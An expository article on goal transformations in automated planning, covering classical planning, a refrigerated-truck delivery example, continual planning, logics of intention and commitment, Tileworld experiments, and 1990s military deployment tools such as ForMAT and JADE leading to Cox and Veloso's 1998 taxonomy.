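# Goal transformations in continuous planning and cognitive agents

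## Goals, plans and what it means to change a goal

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the world, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to one where the goal holds. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to around 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. The Stanford Research Institute developed the STRIPS planner for its robot Shakey in 1971, and planners still use a notation named after STRIPS.

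A planning agent usually treats its goal as fixed. A user supplies the goal, the agent searches for a plan, and if the world changes, the agent changes the plan. In *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning*, Cox and Veloso (1998) argued that changing the plan is often not enough and that a planner must sometimes change the goal too. Telling whether an adjustment changes the goal or only the plan can be hard, and it requires an exact definition of a goal. Classical planning, the simplest and oldest form of planning, provides one.

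### States, actions and goals

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, at the level of detail the planner represents. Aiello and Georgievski use the example of a person who wants to leave home with the keys. Three yes-or-no facts matter: whether the person is inside, whether they have the keys, and whether the door is locked. That makes 2³ = 8 states. The person starts inside, without the keys, behind a locked door, and the goal is to be outside with the keys. Two of the eight states satisfy this goal, because it doesn't specify whether the door is locked.

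An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The preconditions of unlocking the door are that the door is locked and the person has the key, and the effect is that the door is unlocked. A plan is a sequence of actions, such as getting the key, unlocking the door and leaving.

In symbols, the world is a transition system Σ = (S, A, γ), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, and γ(s, a) the state that results from doing action a in state s. A planning problem is a triple P = (Σ, s₀, g), with an initial state s₀ and a goal formula g. A plan π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ solves the problem if the agent can carry out each action in turn and the final state satisfies the formula, written γ(s₀, π) ⊨ g. If no sequence of actions does this, the problem is unsolvable. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) gives the same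 definition in different notation.

Some authors write a set of goal states in place of the formula, as *GenePlan* (2026) does. Little hangs on the choice. Helmert and Röger, in *Planning and Optimization*, their lecture course at Basel, explain that a formula is a compact description of a set of states, and that the goal states are exactly the states that satisfy the goal formula:

S_g = {s ∈ S : s ⊨ g}

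The formula is usually a conjunction, a list of statements that must all be true. Each statement applies a predicate to some objects. In the blocks world, a toy domain in which an agent stacks blocks on a table, on(A,B) means that block A rests directly on block B, and the goal on(A,B) ∧ on(B,C) describes a tower of three blocks. Predicates can also form a hierarchy. If above(A,B) means that A is somewhere higher than B in the same stack, then above is broader than on, because above(A,B) is true whenever on(A,B) is true and also in other states, such as when C is between A and B.

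Classical planning is simple because it makes strong assumptions. Aiello and Georgievski's list includes the assumptions that the world changes only when the agent acts, that time is not represented explicitly, and that a plan either satisfies the goal or fails, with no partial success. The example below violates the first assumption, works around the second, and shows a problem caused by the third.

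### A truck with twelve crates

The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) explains states and goals using truck delivery, a common example in the field. Suppose it is 8:00 and a truck must bring four refrigerated crates from a depot to each of three clinics, North, East and South, by noon. Driving between any two of these four places takes 45 minutes, and loading or unloading four crates takes 15 minutes.

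A state has to record where the truck is (4 possibilities), whether it has working cooling (2), and what the clock reads, in quarter hours from 8:00 to 14:00 (25). The clock is part of the state because the formalism has no other place for time; every action moves it forward. For each crate the state records its position, which is the depot, the truck or one of the clinics (5), and whether it has stayed cold since the start (2). Multiplied out, that is 4 × 2 × 25 × 10¹², or 200 trillion states. Nobody would list them, but the goal takes one line:

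g = deliveredCold(c₁, North) ∧ … ∧ deliveredCold(c₁₂, South) ∧ clock ≤ 12:00

Here deliveredCold(c, k) is true when crate c is at clinic k and has stayed cold all the way. A broader predicate, delivered(c, k), is true whenever the crate is at the clinic, whether or not it stayed cold.

The goal g fixes the position and condition of every crate, but the truck may be at any of 4 places, its cooling may be on or off, and the clock may show any of the 17 quarter hours up to noon, so 4 × 2 × 17 = 136 states satisfy g. Some of these states cannot be reached, such as those in which every crate is already at its clinic at 8:00. They are still goal states, because a goal state is any state that would count as success, whether or not the truck can get there.

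A plan of nine actions achieves the goal. The truck loads three batches of four crates and leaves at 8:45. It reaches North at 9:30, East at 10:30 and South at 11:30, unloads four crates at each stop, and finishes at 11:45, 15 minutes early.

At 9:45, as the truck is about to leave North, the refrigeration unit fails. The insulated body stays cold for 75 minutes, until 11:00. After that, any crate inside counts as warm. No action in the plan caused the failure, so it falls outside the classical model, and the agent learns of it only because it monitors the world while carrying out the plan.

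It could carry on with the plan. East would get its crates cold at 10:45 and South would get warm ones an hour later. Eight of the twelve statements about crates would be true at the end, but by the classical definition the plan would have failed, because a conjunction is false if any part of it is false. But carrying on is sometimes right. If the unit had failed at 10:45 instead, the last crates would still have arrived cold, and the breakdown would have needed no response.

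Now suppose that North has spare ice, which takes 15 minutes to pack and keeps the load cold for the rest of the morning. The planner can then repair the plan by inserting one action and keeping the four that remain. The truck reaches East at 10:45 and South at 11:45, and unloads the last crate at exactly noon. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* defines plan repair as solving one planning problem with the help of a plan for a similar one, in this case the problem with a working refrigerator.

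The planner could also discard the rest of the old plan and search from scratch for a new plan with the same goal. It might return a plan that packs the ice, visits South first and East second, and also finishes at noon. This plan satisfies the goal formula just as well as the repaired one, but the staff at East would wait 75 minutes longer than they expected, rather than 15. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues study this difference, using "stability" to mean how closely a new plan resembles the old one.

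Without the ice, the problem becomes unsolvable, so neither repairing the plan nor searching for a new one can succeed. The truck can unload at only one of the two remaining clinics before 11:00, so no sequence of actions delivers all eight remaining crates cold. The agent can carry on and fail, stop, or change the goal.

### Comparing the goal states

These responses are easy to confuse because a changed goal nearly always changes the plan too, and an onlooker sees only what the truck does. A truck that skips South may be following a new goal or a bad plan for the old one. Comparing the set of goal states before and after separates the two cases. If the sets are identical, the goal is the same, no matter how much the plan or the wording of the formula differs. Repairing the plan and replanning from scratch both leave the 136 states as they were. If the sets differ, the goal has changed,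 and the relation between the sets shows how it changed.

| New goal | Goal states | Relation to the original 136 | Is there a plan at 9:45, without ice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South's four crates may arrive warm | 2,176 | includes all of them | yes |
| No requirement on South's four crates | 1,360,000 | includes all of them | yes |
| Deadline of 13:00 | 168 | includes all of them | no |
| Deadline of 11:45 | 128 | lies within them | no |
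| South's four crates go to East | 136 | shares none of them | yes |

In the row for the 13:00 deadline, the later deadline relaxes the goal, since every state that counted as success before still counts, but the problem remains unsolvable. Heat stops the truck, so another hour adds only goal states that are also unreachable. A change helps only if it brings at least one reachable state into the set of goal states, so the agent needs some idea of why the old goal failed.

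The raw counts of goal states mean little, because they depend on what the planner records. If it also recorded whether the truck's radio was on, every figure in the table would double. It is more reliable to check whether one goal's states include all of another's. Every state in which South gets its own crates, warm or cold, also satisfies the goal with no requirement on those crates, so allowing warm delivery is the smaller concession. The goal states show what the agent has given up, but someone still has to judge what it was worth. If the crates hold a vaccine that heat destroys, warm delivery is worth no more to the clinic than no delivery.

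The last row shows another limit of the comparison, which is that it doesn't measure how similar two goals are. Sending South's crates to East keeps all of them cold, and staff from South could fetch them in the afternoon, so most people would call that a close substitute. Yet the new goal shares no state with the old one, because no crate can be at two clinics at once. The comparison establishes only that a goal has changed, and whether the agent now accepts more, less or something else. To judge similarity, an agent needs further knowledge, such as a hierarchy of predicates or a map of which clinics are near each other. Cox and Veloso's taxonomy of goal transformations is an attempt to organize the possible changes.

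### Planning while acting

Cox and Veloso were writing about continuous planning, which they define as planning "in a world under continual change". If all planning happened before all acting, the planner would have little reason to change a goal itself. It would report that the problem was unsolvable, and the user would ask for something else. *A Survey of Research in Distributed, Continual Planning* (desJardins, Durfee and colleagues, 1999) describes the same practice from the agent's side: the agent alternates between planning and execution, allows for uncertainty about the present and future state of the world, and plans again when the situation changes or an action fails. Brenner and Nebel (2009), in *Continual planning and acting in dynamic multiagent environments*, prefer "continual" to "continuous" because the process is repeatedly interrupted and partly postponed, while "continuous"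 would suggest that it never pauses.

Postponing part of the planning can avoid very large plans. Brenner and Nebel describe a robot that must visit every room of an apartment without knowing which doors are open. A plan that covered every combination of open and closed doors in advance could need a number of branches exponential in the number of doors. Their agent instead plans as far as the next useful observation, makes that observation, and then plans the rest.

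Their basic algorithm is short enough to follow in full. It takes a state S and a goal G. As long as S does not satisfy G, the agent checks whether its plan still works and replans if necessary. If the planner finds no plan, the agent returns "cannot achieve goal G" and stops. Otherwise it takes the next action in the plan, observes what happened, updates S and goes round again. The state and the plan change on every pass, and G never does. (In their version for several agents, accepting a colleague's request adds a temporary subgoal to G.)

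This works well as long as the goal remains achievable. Brenner and Nebel simulated several agents that had to reach target cells on a ten-by-ten grid while getting in each other's way. When the agents could see five cells and kept their memories for five cycles, all of them reached their targets in 99% of runs. This fell to 37% when they could see only one cell and had no memory. The remaining runs counted as failures, and an agent whose target stayed blocked could not settle for the cell next to it.

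If the truck runs in the same loop without ice, the result is worse than if it had carried on. At 9:45 the planner finds no plan, so the agent returns its message and stops. Eight crates are left in a warming truck, though four of them could have reached East cold. The same message would have done no harm before the truck left the depot. Once execution has begun, part of the goal is already achieved, time is passing, and the agent may be the only party able to choose what to do next.

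A goal can also become pointless while it is still achievable. In *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) imagine a service robot with delivery orders to prepare and a request for coffee. The robot can put off the coffee until it has finished more urgent jobs, but if the person who asked for it has left the building by then, the request no longer matters. No plan has failed, so an agent that monitors only its plans would still deliver the coffee. They call the wider task "goal reasoning" and list among its open problems how an agent should monitor its current goals and adapt or drop some of them if needed.

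The message "cannot achieve goal G" is also hard to justify. Aiello and Georgievski note that deciding whether a classical planning problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with problem size. An agent in the middle of a task cannot wait for a worst-case search to finish. Brenner and Nebel cut off each call to the planner after ten seconds, but a planner that runs out of time has not shown that no plan exists. In the truck example, simple arithmetic shows that the goal is impossible. In larger problems, an agent that changes its goal because it found no plan may be giving up a goal it could have achieved.

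## 1990 to 1991: Rules for when an agent may drop a goal

Before Cox and Veloso catalogued the ways a goal can change, theorists of rational agents asked the narrower question of when an agent should keep a goal and when it may drop it. The question came from philosophy. Michael Bratman had argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire, because it commits a person to a course of action. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) lists what Bratman expected this commitment to do. An intention gives the agent the problem of how to carry it out, rules out conflicting intentions, and leads the agent to check whether an attempt succeeded and to try again if it failed. An agent that reconsidered every decision at every moment would lose these benefits, but one that never reconsidered would keep pursuing goals that had become pointless, such as delivering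 vaccine that is too warm to use.

### Persistent goals

In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) stated in logic the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. They meant the theory as a specification for agent designers, so "belief" can mean whatever the agent's model of the world represents.

In their logic, a possible world is one complete sequence of events, past and future. BEL(p) is true when p holds in every world the agent considers possible, and GOAL(p) is true when p holds in every world the agent has chosen. "Later p" means that p is false now and will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, the master's thesis behind the 2007 paper, restates the central definition, the persistent goal:

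P-GOAL(p) ≡ GOAL(later p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(later p) )

The first two parts describe an ordinary goal of achievement, in which the agent wants p to become true and believes that it isn't true yet. The third part adds the commitment that the agent will not drop the goal before it believes either that p is now true or that p will never be true.

The definition lets an agent drop a goal on these two grounds, and another assumption requires it to. Cohen and Levesque require the worlds an agent chooses to be among those it considers possible, a condition they call realism. If the agent believes that p will never be true, then p stays false in every world it considers possible, and therefore in every world it can choose, so "later p" can no longer be its goal. The same reasoning applies if it believes p is already true.

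Suppose the truck has a persistent goal to deliver all twelve crates cold by noon. After the breakdown, without ice, the agent believes this is impossible and the goal lapses. The agent is then no longer committed to delivering the four crates that could still reach East cold. As Creel notes in a list of the definition's properties, a persistent goal for p ∧ q does not imply separate persistent goals for p and q. Once q is impossible, so is the conjunction, and the agent may drop p too.

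Giving the truck a separate persistent goal for each clinic causes a different problem. Each cold delivery, to East or to South, is still possible on its own, so the agent has no ground for dropping either goal. But it can't keep both, because no world it considers possible contains both deliveries. The definition doesn't list conflict between goals as a ground for dropping one. Its third part depends on what the agent goes on to do, so an agent that gave up the delivery to South to save the one to East would never have had a persistent goal for South. Creel notes a related oddity, that an agent can be mistaken about its own commitments.

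Cohen and Levesque also have a weaker version, the relativized persistent goal, which names a reason q for having the goal. Its third part has one more ground for dropping:

BEFORE( BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p) ∨ BEL(¬q), ¬GOAL(later p) )

This lets the service robot drop its coffee goal as soon as it learns that the customer has gone, provided the goal is relative to the customer being there to drink it. The reason can also be another goal. A truck that packs ice to keep crates cold can stop packing once it has dropped the goal of keeping them cold. Conflicts can be handled the same way, if someone has made the goal for South relative to not depriving East of its crates. However, the designer has to anticipate the reason and write it into the goal.

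The short list of grounds for dropping a goal also has a strange consequence when Cohen and Levesque add the assumption that no agent pursues an unachieved goal forever. Creel retells an example by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, who imagined having a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never comes to believe that this is impossible, and he is never wrong when he believes that Kohl is on the summit. By assumption, he must eventually drop the goal, and since he can't drop it as impossible, he must at some point believe that Kohl is there. That belief must be true, so Kohl really is on the summit at that point, even if neither man has done anything.

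Creel repairs this by assuming that a committed agent doesn't procrastinate forever. Unless it comes to believe the goal is impossible, it eventually forms a plan that it expects to work and acts on it. With this assumption, the agent has to act to get from wanting a result to achieving it. The assumption doesn't address the other half of the problem, which is that people give up goals for reasons such as cost or fatigue while still believing them achievable. The unrelativized definition doesn't allow for this.

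### Foreseen side effects

A theory of commitment has to distinguish what an agent intends from the side effects it expects. A patient who goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled believes that the filling will hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain and would be pleased if the dentist found a painless method. If she were committed to the pain, she would treat a painless filling as a failure and look for another way to feel pain.

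Realism, which requires every world an agent chooses to be one it considers possible, makes it difficult to keep expected side effects from becoming goals. If a patient gets a filling in every world she has chosen, and fillings come with pain in every world she considers possible, then there is pain in every chosen world. The pain is therefore a goal, because GOAL(p) and BEL(p → q) together imply GOAL(q). Worse, anything the agent believes becomes a goal, including that the earth is round.

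Cohen and Levesque accept this for plain goals and use persistence to distinguish the pain from the filling. An agent can drop a persistent goal only if she believes that she has achieved it or that she never will. The patient could drop the goal of being in pain just because she stopped believing that fillings hurt, so that goal was never persistent.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this works only if her belief changes at some point. A patient who always believes that fillings hurt still has the pain as a persistent goal. Even then, the implication has formal exceptions, and Creel lists it as invalid. For example, if she learns that the tooth can't be filled, she drops the goal of pain along with the goal of the filling, although she could still be hurt in other ways. But if she believes she is not in pain until the filling is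 done, and it is done, then she was just as committed to the pain as to the filling. Whether she intended to suffer therefore depends on how the appointment went, which doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of intention. Creel and colleagues concede that some of the problem remains in their own revision of the theory.

Rao and Georgeff solve this by loosening the link between goals and beliefs. Their belief, desire and intention (BDI) model treats intention as a basic attitude, like belief and desire, whereas Cohen and Levesque defined it in terms of goals and beliefs. Each world is a tree whose branches are the choices open to the agent. Every world the agent considers possible must have a matching goal world, which contains only some of its branches, but there can also be goal worlds that match no world the agent considers possible. The patient has her filling without pain in one of these. A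 goal must hold in all goal worlds, so the pain isn't a goal, even if she firmly and permanently expects it. She can still plan for it, for instance by bringing a painkiller.

This agrees with the definition of goal states used for the truck. A state in which the tooth is filled and nothing hurts satisfies the goal "tooth filled" even if no action leads to it. Cohen and Levesque's realism excludes such states, so the side effects look like part of the goal.

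### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff then separate the question of what an intention is from the question of how long an agent keeps it. They state the second as an axiom that a designer can swap for another. The strictest one is blind commitment:

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇p) until BEL(p) )

Here ◇p means that p is true at some time, "inevitable" means on every branch of the tree, and "optional" means on at least one. An agent that intends to bring about p keeps the intention until it believes that p is true. For single-minded commitment, the condition after "until" becomes BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p), so the agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes that p can be reached. For open-minded commitment, the condition becomes BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p), so the agent also drops the intention if p is no longer among its goals.

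| Commitment | Believes p achieved | No longer believes p achievable | No longer has p as a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | may drop | must keep | must keep |
| Single-minded | may drop | may drop | must keep |
| Open-minded | may drop | may drop | may drop |

The open-minded agent needs no separate rule for dropping a goal it no longer believes is achievable. Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable, so it loses a goal as soon as it stops believing this about that goal.

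The same requirement also restricts what the blind agent can believe. Every intention must also be a goal, and every goal must seem achievable, so an agent that can't drop its intention can't believe that the intention is unachievable. A blindly committed truck without ice would have to keep believing that East and South could both get cold crates. The commitment therefore fixes the agent's beliefs and goals along with its intention, and the "must keep" entries in the table describe situations that the axioms exclude.

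Rao and Georgeff match their categories to Cohen and Levesque's earlier theory. An agent with a plain persistent goal corresponds to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true, and an agent with a relativized goal corresponds to an open-minded agent whose beliefs are true. The first match is inexact because Cohen and Levesque's agent can give up only if it believes its goal will never come true, whereas a single-minded agent only has to stop believing the goal is achievable. The difference matters when a planner runs out of time without finding a plan. Cohen and Levesque's agent must carry on, at the risk of pursuing an impossible goal for a long time. A single-minded agent may stop if the failed search leaves it unsure, so it risks abandoning an achievable goal. The logic gives a designer no way to determine which mistake is worse.

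An agent can also mix these strategies. Rao and Georgeff single out an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It can change its goals, but once it has chosen a way to achieve one, it doesn't reconsider that choice as long as the chosen way remains possible.

Rao and Georgeff prove that, given some further assumptions, each kind of agent ends up believing that it has achieved what it intended. The blind agent does so simply because the axioms forbid it to hold an intention forever and let it drop one only when it believes it has achieved it. The first versions of these theorems hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, as they acknowledge. Their better version is about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends to do and, after each action, still believes what it expected to believe. That condition is reasonable in a world without surprises,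 but it no longer holds if, for example, a refrigeration unit fails on the road.

### How often to reconsider

An agent can follow any of these rules only if it notices that a trigger has occurred, and checking takes time. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, criticizes Cohen and Levesque's account of commitment on related grounds. For Singh, being committed means reconsidering only occasionally, which helps an agent that has limited time to think while the world keeps changing. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, published the same year, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tried to find out by experiment how often an agent should reconsider.

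Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified form of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had introduced in 1990. In the original, an agent pushes tiles into holes. Kinny and Georgeff removed the tiles, so the agent scored by steering round obstacles to reach a hole. Holes appeared and disappeared, and they were worth different amounts. The agent's effectiveness was its score divided by the total value of all the holes that had appeared. The rate of world change was the speed of the world's clock relative to the agent's, so at a high rate more holes came and went in the time the agent needed for one move.

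A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff also varied planning time, which matters a good deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hole is twelve moves away, each move takes one unit of time and each round of planning takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 14 units, while the cautious agent plans before every move and arrives after 36. If the hole lasts 20 units, only the bold agent reaches it in time. But if the hole vanishes after 5 units, the bold agent still has nine pointless moves to make, while the cautious agent turns to another hole within three units of the change.

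Every agent became less effective as the world changed faster. In slowly changing worlds the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones spent time rechecking plans that were still good. In fast-changing worlds the cautious agents did better, because they wasted fewer moves on holes that had disappeared and could take advantage of new ones. Boldness was favoured more when planning took longer. No fixed degree of commitment was best in every world, so a designer would need to know roughly how fast the world changes before choosing one.

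Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that reconsidered in response to particular events. A bold agent that replanned when its target hole disappeared did better than one that continued with its plan. This is close to the single-minded rule, with the agent checking its goal when it needs to. Tileworld makes this check unusually easy because the agent sees the whole grid without effort and can be certain when a hole has disappeared. The truck's agent has to infer from a warming refrigerator and a road map that its goal is out of reach.

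When a Tileworld agent gives up on a hole, it picks another that the simulator has already put on the grid. The truck has no ready-made goals to choose from. After the breakdown it could let South's crates arrive warm, take them to East, or park, and the dropping rules treat all of these alike. The rules determine only whether the agent may drop the old goal. They don't rank a new goal that keeps most of the old one above a goal that keeps none of it, and they have no operation that turns "all twelve cold" into "eight cold, four warm". Rao and Georgeff say that they deal only with maintaining intentions, and leave forming and modifying them for later work. Logics for adding and revising goals followed from 2005 on, but by then planning researchers had already met the problem in practical work.

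## 1996 to 1998: Military planning tools whose goals did not stay fixed

In the 1990s, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory ran a joint initiative on software for two kinds of military planning. Air-campaign planning decides what an air force should attack or defend, and with which aircraft. Force-deployment planning decides which units to send to a crisis, and when and how they should travel. A relief operation after a hurricane needs a deployment plan but no air campaign. AAAI (1996), the American association for AI research, published a collection of the initiative's work with separate papers on each kind of planning. Cox and Veloso worked on a tool for force deployment, but air campaigns show more clearly how military objectives depend on each other.

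### Air campaigns: from objectives to sorties

An air campaign plan is a hierarchy of objectives. Russ and Valente, in *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions*, describe how planners break broad strategic objectives into narrower ones until each is assigned to one aircraft on one mission. Kingston and Lydiard (1996), in *Multi-Perspective Models of the Air Campaign Planning Process*, distinguish the theatre commander's objectives, air objectives, air tasks and targets. The campaign plan covers about six months. Staff use it to write an order that assigns sorties, or individual flights, for a single day. The order takes 36 hours to write and covers 24, so by the end of that day the oldest decisions made in writing it are about 60 hours old.

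Kingston and Lydiard's draft includes objections from Checkmate, a group of expert air planners at the Pentagon who thought much of it was wrong. In the draft, planners who find a commander's objectives unreasonable argue for a different approach, and the commander sometimes then relaxes the guidance. Checkmate replied that this was not negotiation but "more of a feedback loop". The draft also describes the rules of engagement, which limit how forces may fight, as never negotiable, but Checkmate said that even these are negotiable and change while the plan is being carried out.

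*A representation and library for objectives in air campaign plans* (Valente, Swartout and Gil, 1996) proposed a more structured way of writing these objectives, so that a program called INSPECT could check a plan for consistency. Russ and Valente built an assistant that suggests how to break an objective down and shows the assumptions behind each suggestion. In their example of protecting friendly shipping lanes, the assistant includes defence against enemy attack because the enemy can damage the lanes, but leaves out defence against attack by sea because no enemy ships are in range.

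If enemy ships later come within range, the assistant can recommend adding the missing objective. If an assumption behind an existing objective fails, it can recommend removing that objective. The user can overrule either recommendation. An assumption has the same role as the reason in Cohen and Levesque's relativized goal, but the assistant also proposes a new objective when a reason for it appears.

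The hierarchy makes it harder to distinguish changing a goal from changing a plan. If a squadron is ordered to defend a port, defending it is the squadron's goal. For the theatre commander, it may be only a step towards keeping supplies moving, in which case cancelling the defence changes the squadron's goal and the commander's plan. Comparing goal states can still distinguish a goal change from a plan change, but only after someone has specified whose goal to compare.

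### Force deployment and ForMAT

A deployment plan is essentially a large table of the combat and support units to move, with their origins, destinations, transport and dates. Mulvehill, Hyde and Rager (2001) explain in *Joint Assistant for Deployment and Execution (JADE)* that an early version may specify only "fighter aircraft", which planners later replace with an actual unit. The plan may then be stored for years until it is needed in a crisis, and by then planners usually have to modify it.

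ForMAT, the Force Management and Analysis Tool, helped people do this by reusing old plans. Development began at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Its basic unit is the force module, a group of forces that together meet a mission requirement, typically with supplies for at least 30 days. One module for relief work in Honduras after Hurricane Mitch has 19 entries, including a heavy engineer battalion, a helicopter company, an air ambulance unit and a laundry service. Users label modules with features such as location, function and goal. The Honduras module's goals are DISASTER-RELIEF and CONSTRUCT-BYPASS.

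To build a new plan, a user searches the library for modules with suitable features, then copies and edits them. The search can require exact matches or use a hierarchy of feature values to find more general ones. For example, Mulvehill and colleagues describe a humanitarian mission that must bring medical support and airlift to hurricane victims on Kauai, Hawaii. The user's query joins the requirements with "and", but ForMAT returns any module that meets at least one of them. Such a query is much easier to satisfy than a classical goal, but the user must then combine the partial matches into a plan that covers the whole mission.

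ForMAT suited the way people already worked. *Supporting Combined Human and Machine Planning* (1997) points out that human planners often retrieve past cases and adapt them. But a table of units and dates doesn't show which units could stay at home if, for example, a blocked road turned out to be open. To work that out, a planner needs to know why each unit was included.

### Prodigy/Analogy and the reasons for a plan

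Prodigy/Analogy, a planner from Carnegie Mellon University, stores such reasons with its plans. The underlying planner, Prodigy, works backwards from the goal. It takes a goal statement that is not yet true, chooses an action that would make it true, and turns that action's unmet preconditions into subgoals. It repeats this until every goal statement is true.

*Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY* (Veloso and Carbonell, 1993) illustrates the method with a rocket that must carry two objects from A to B and can't fly back. If the planner delivers the first object before considering the second, the rocket is at B and the second object is stuck at A. Prodigy has to search to find that it should load both objects before the flight. It then stores the successful plan as a case, recording for each decision which goal the step served, what the alternatives were, why any that it tried had failed, and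 whether a rule or an earlier case guided the choice.

When a similar problem comes up, Prodigy replays the case one decision at a time and checks whether the reasons for each one still hold. Suppose the new problem involves two other objects, one of which is already at B. The only reason for loading that object was to get it to B, so Prodigy can skip that step and keep the rest of the plan. If it had stored only the actions, it would have to work out again which ones still had a purpose. Veloso and Carbonell found large savings on transport problems with the same structure as the stored ones, and smaller savings on job-scheduling and robot problems that shared only part of their structure with earlier cases.

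### Joining the two systems

In *Rationale-Supported Mixed-Initiative Case-Based Planning*, Veloso, Mulvehill and Cox (1997) connected ForMAT and Prodigy/Analogy so that they exchanged messages while a person was building a deployment plan. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step. Prodigy had a record of the reasons for its plans because it had found them by search, but ForMAT's plans came from people and had no such record. Veloso and colleagues therefore let users state their objectives and link them, which gave the system reasons it could store and reuse. In a review of plan rationale, Polyak and Tate argue more generally that systems in which people and programs plan together need to record the rationale explicitly.

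The successor system, JADE, added PARKA, a University of Maryland database for large hierarchies of knowledge. As Mulvehill and colleagues describe it, ForMAT supplies the mission goals and information about the current situation, and a linking program passes them to Prodigy. Prodigy compares them with its past plans and sends back suggestions, such as which force modules to use or which entire plan is most similar. ForMAT's own data produce further reminders, for instance that the forces must go to a particular place.

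For the hurricane mission, JADE suggested changing the destinations in the copied modules to places in or near Honduras. It also suggested that the user copy, create or modify a module for each mission goal. The user could accept, reject or ignore each suggestion. Prodigy could generate a whole deployment plan, but in JADE it only gave advice, and the user decided what to send where.

### Objectives a planner could not take as given

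The goals in JADE's suggestions for Honduras were HUMANITARIAN-ASSISTANCE, DISASTER-RELIEF, SEND-TROOPS, CONSTRUCT-BYPASS and TEMP-BRIDGES. A person can easily understand this list, but it's a poor goal for a classical planner. Cox and Veloso had described the reasons in 1997, based on their experience connecting Prodigy to ForMAT. Users expressed goals as actions as well as states, chose very different levels of generality, and mixed final goals with steps towards them.

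Sending troops is an action, but Prodigy's goals describe states. If no action in its domain has "send troops" as an effect, the search fails with what Veloso and Carbonell call "no relevant operators". Someone could rewrite the goal as a state in which engineers are in Honduras, but that is a slightly different goal. If engineers were already there before the hurricane, it is satisfied at once and the planner sends nobody. To express the original instruction, the state would also have to record that the troops had made the journey, much as deliveredCold recorded whether a crate had stayed cold all the way.

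Humanitarian assistance is too general in a different way, because it has no definite set of goal states until someone decides how much food, shelter and medical care is enough. Prodigy can handle some general goals because it arranges the objects in a domain in a hierarchy of types. When a goal can be met by any engineer unit, for example, the planner can choose one. But it can't work out from the word "assistance" what the victims need.

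Building a bypass is probably only a means of getting relief past a blocked road. If the user enters it as a goal alongside disaster relief, the planner has to achieve both, even if the road is open. Similarly, if "pack ice" were added to the truck's goal, a truck with working refrigeration would still have to stop for ice, because delivering the crates cold without it would no longer count as success. If the bypass is a subgoal of disaster relief, the planner can drop it when the road opens. The list of goals doesn't show which of these the user meant, so the links between objectives matter.

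Cox and Veloso reported adapting Prodigy to all three kinds of input, but goals that change after planning has begun remained a problem. Prodigy can fit an old plan to a new goal by replaying a case, but someone has to supply the new goal. JADE also relied on someone to supply it. If a commander reduced a mission from disaster relief to search and rescue, the user could enter the new goal and look for other units. The suggestions that Mulvehill and colleagues describe are about forces, locations and past plans. None is to reduce the mission because too few aircraft are available, which is the kind of change that Cox and Veloso catalogued in 1998.

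### What JADE's trials measured

The developers' main claim for JADE was speed. In *JADE* (1999), Mulvehill and Caroli wrote that building a deployment plan took days or weeks and that JADE was meant to cut this to about an hour. Its library then held 33 plans, 431 force modules and 17,169 lines describing units, drawn from exercises and hypothetical operations. The 2001 report says JADE would produce a preliminary plan in less than an hour. Neither report describes a timed comparison, and the faster plan may be less complete, since both say that reusing old plans yields "an 80% deployment solution".

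Two exercises provide better evidence that people could use the system under realistic conditions. In December 1999, a trained operator on a Navy ship edited the deployment plan in JADE when other tools had a problem, and Pacific Command then imported the result into the military's standard planning system. In a larger exercise the following year, the Joint Expeditionary Force Experiment, evaluators found that JADE met the required standard for its core functions, which included linking force modules to mission objectives and using a commander's guidance to revise a plan. Its technical rating was "ready for use", but the rating from military users and the overall rating were both "jury's still out".

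Mulvehill and colleagues reported that planners made poor use of ForMAT's features when searching, found the search screen too complicated, and were often puzzled about how to reuse an old plan. Novices tended to use an editor that built a query from phrases they clicked on in the mission guidance. Users also liked a change that made JADE start a search as soon as they accepted a suggestion. This is some evidence that stated objectives helped people find material for a plan. Veloso and colleagues had made the stronger claim that the automated suggestions made human planners more efficient, but the JADE trials did not compare planners with and without Prodigy's advice.

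## 1998: The catalogue of goal transformations

JADE could propose different forces for a relief mission, but only its user could decide to scale the mission down. Cox and Veloso wanted a planner to make such decisions. Planners at the time responded to new information by refining the plan they were building. Cox and Veloso extended one so that, when the world changed, it chose a suitable modification of its goals and then solved the modified problem completely. They called these modifications goal transformations, drew up a taxonomy of them, and implemented several, with particular attention to changes in resources.

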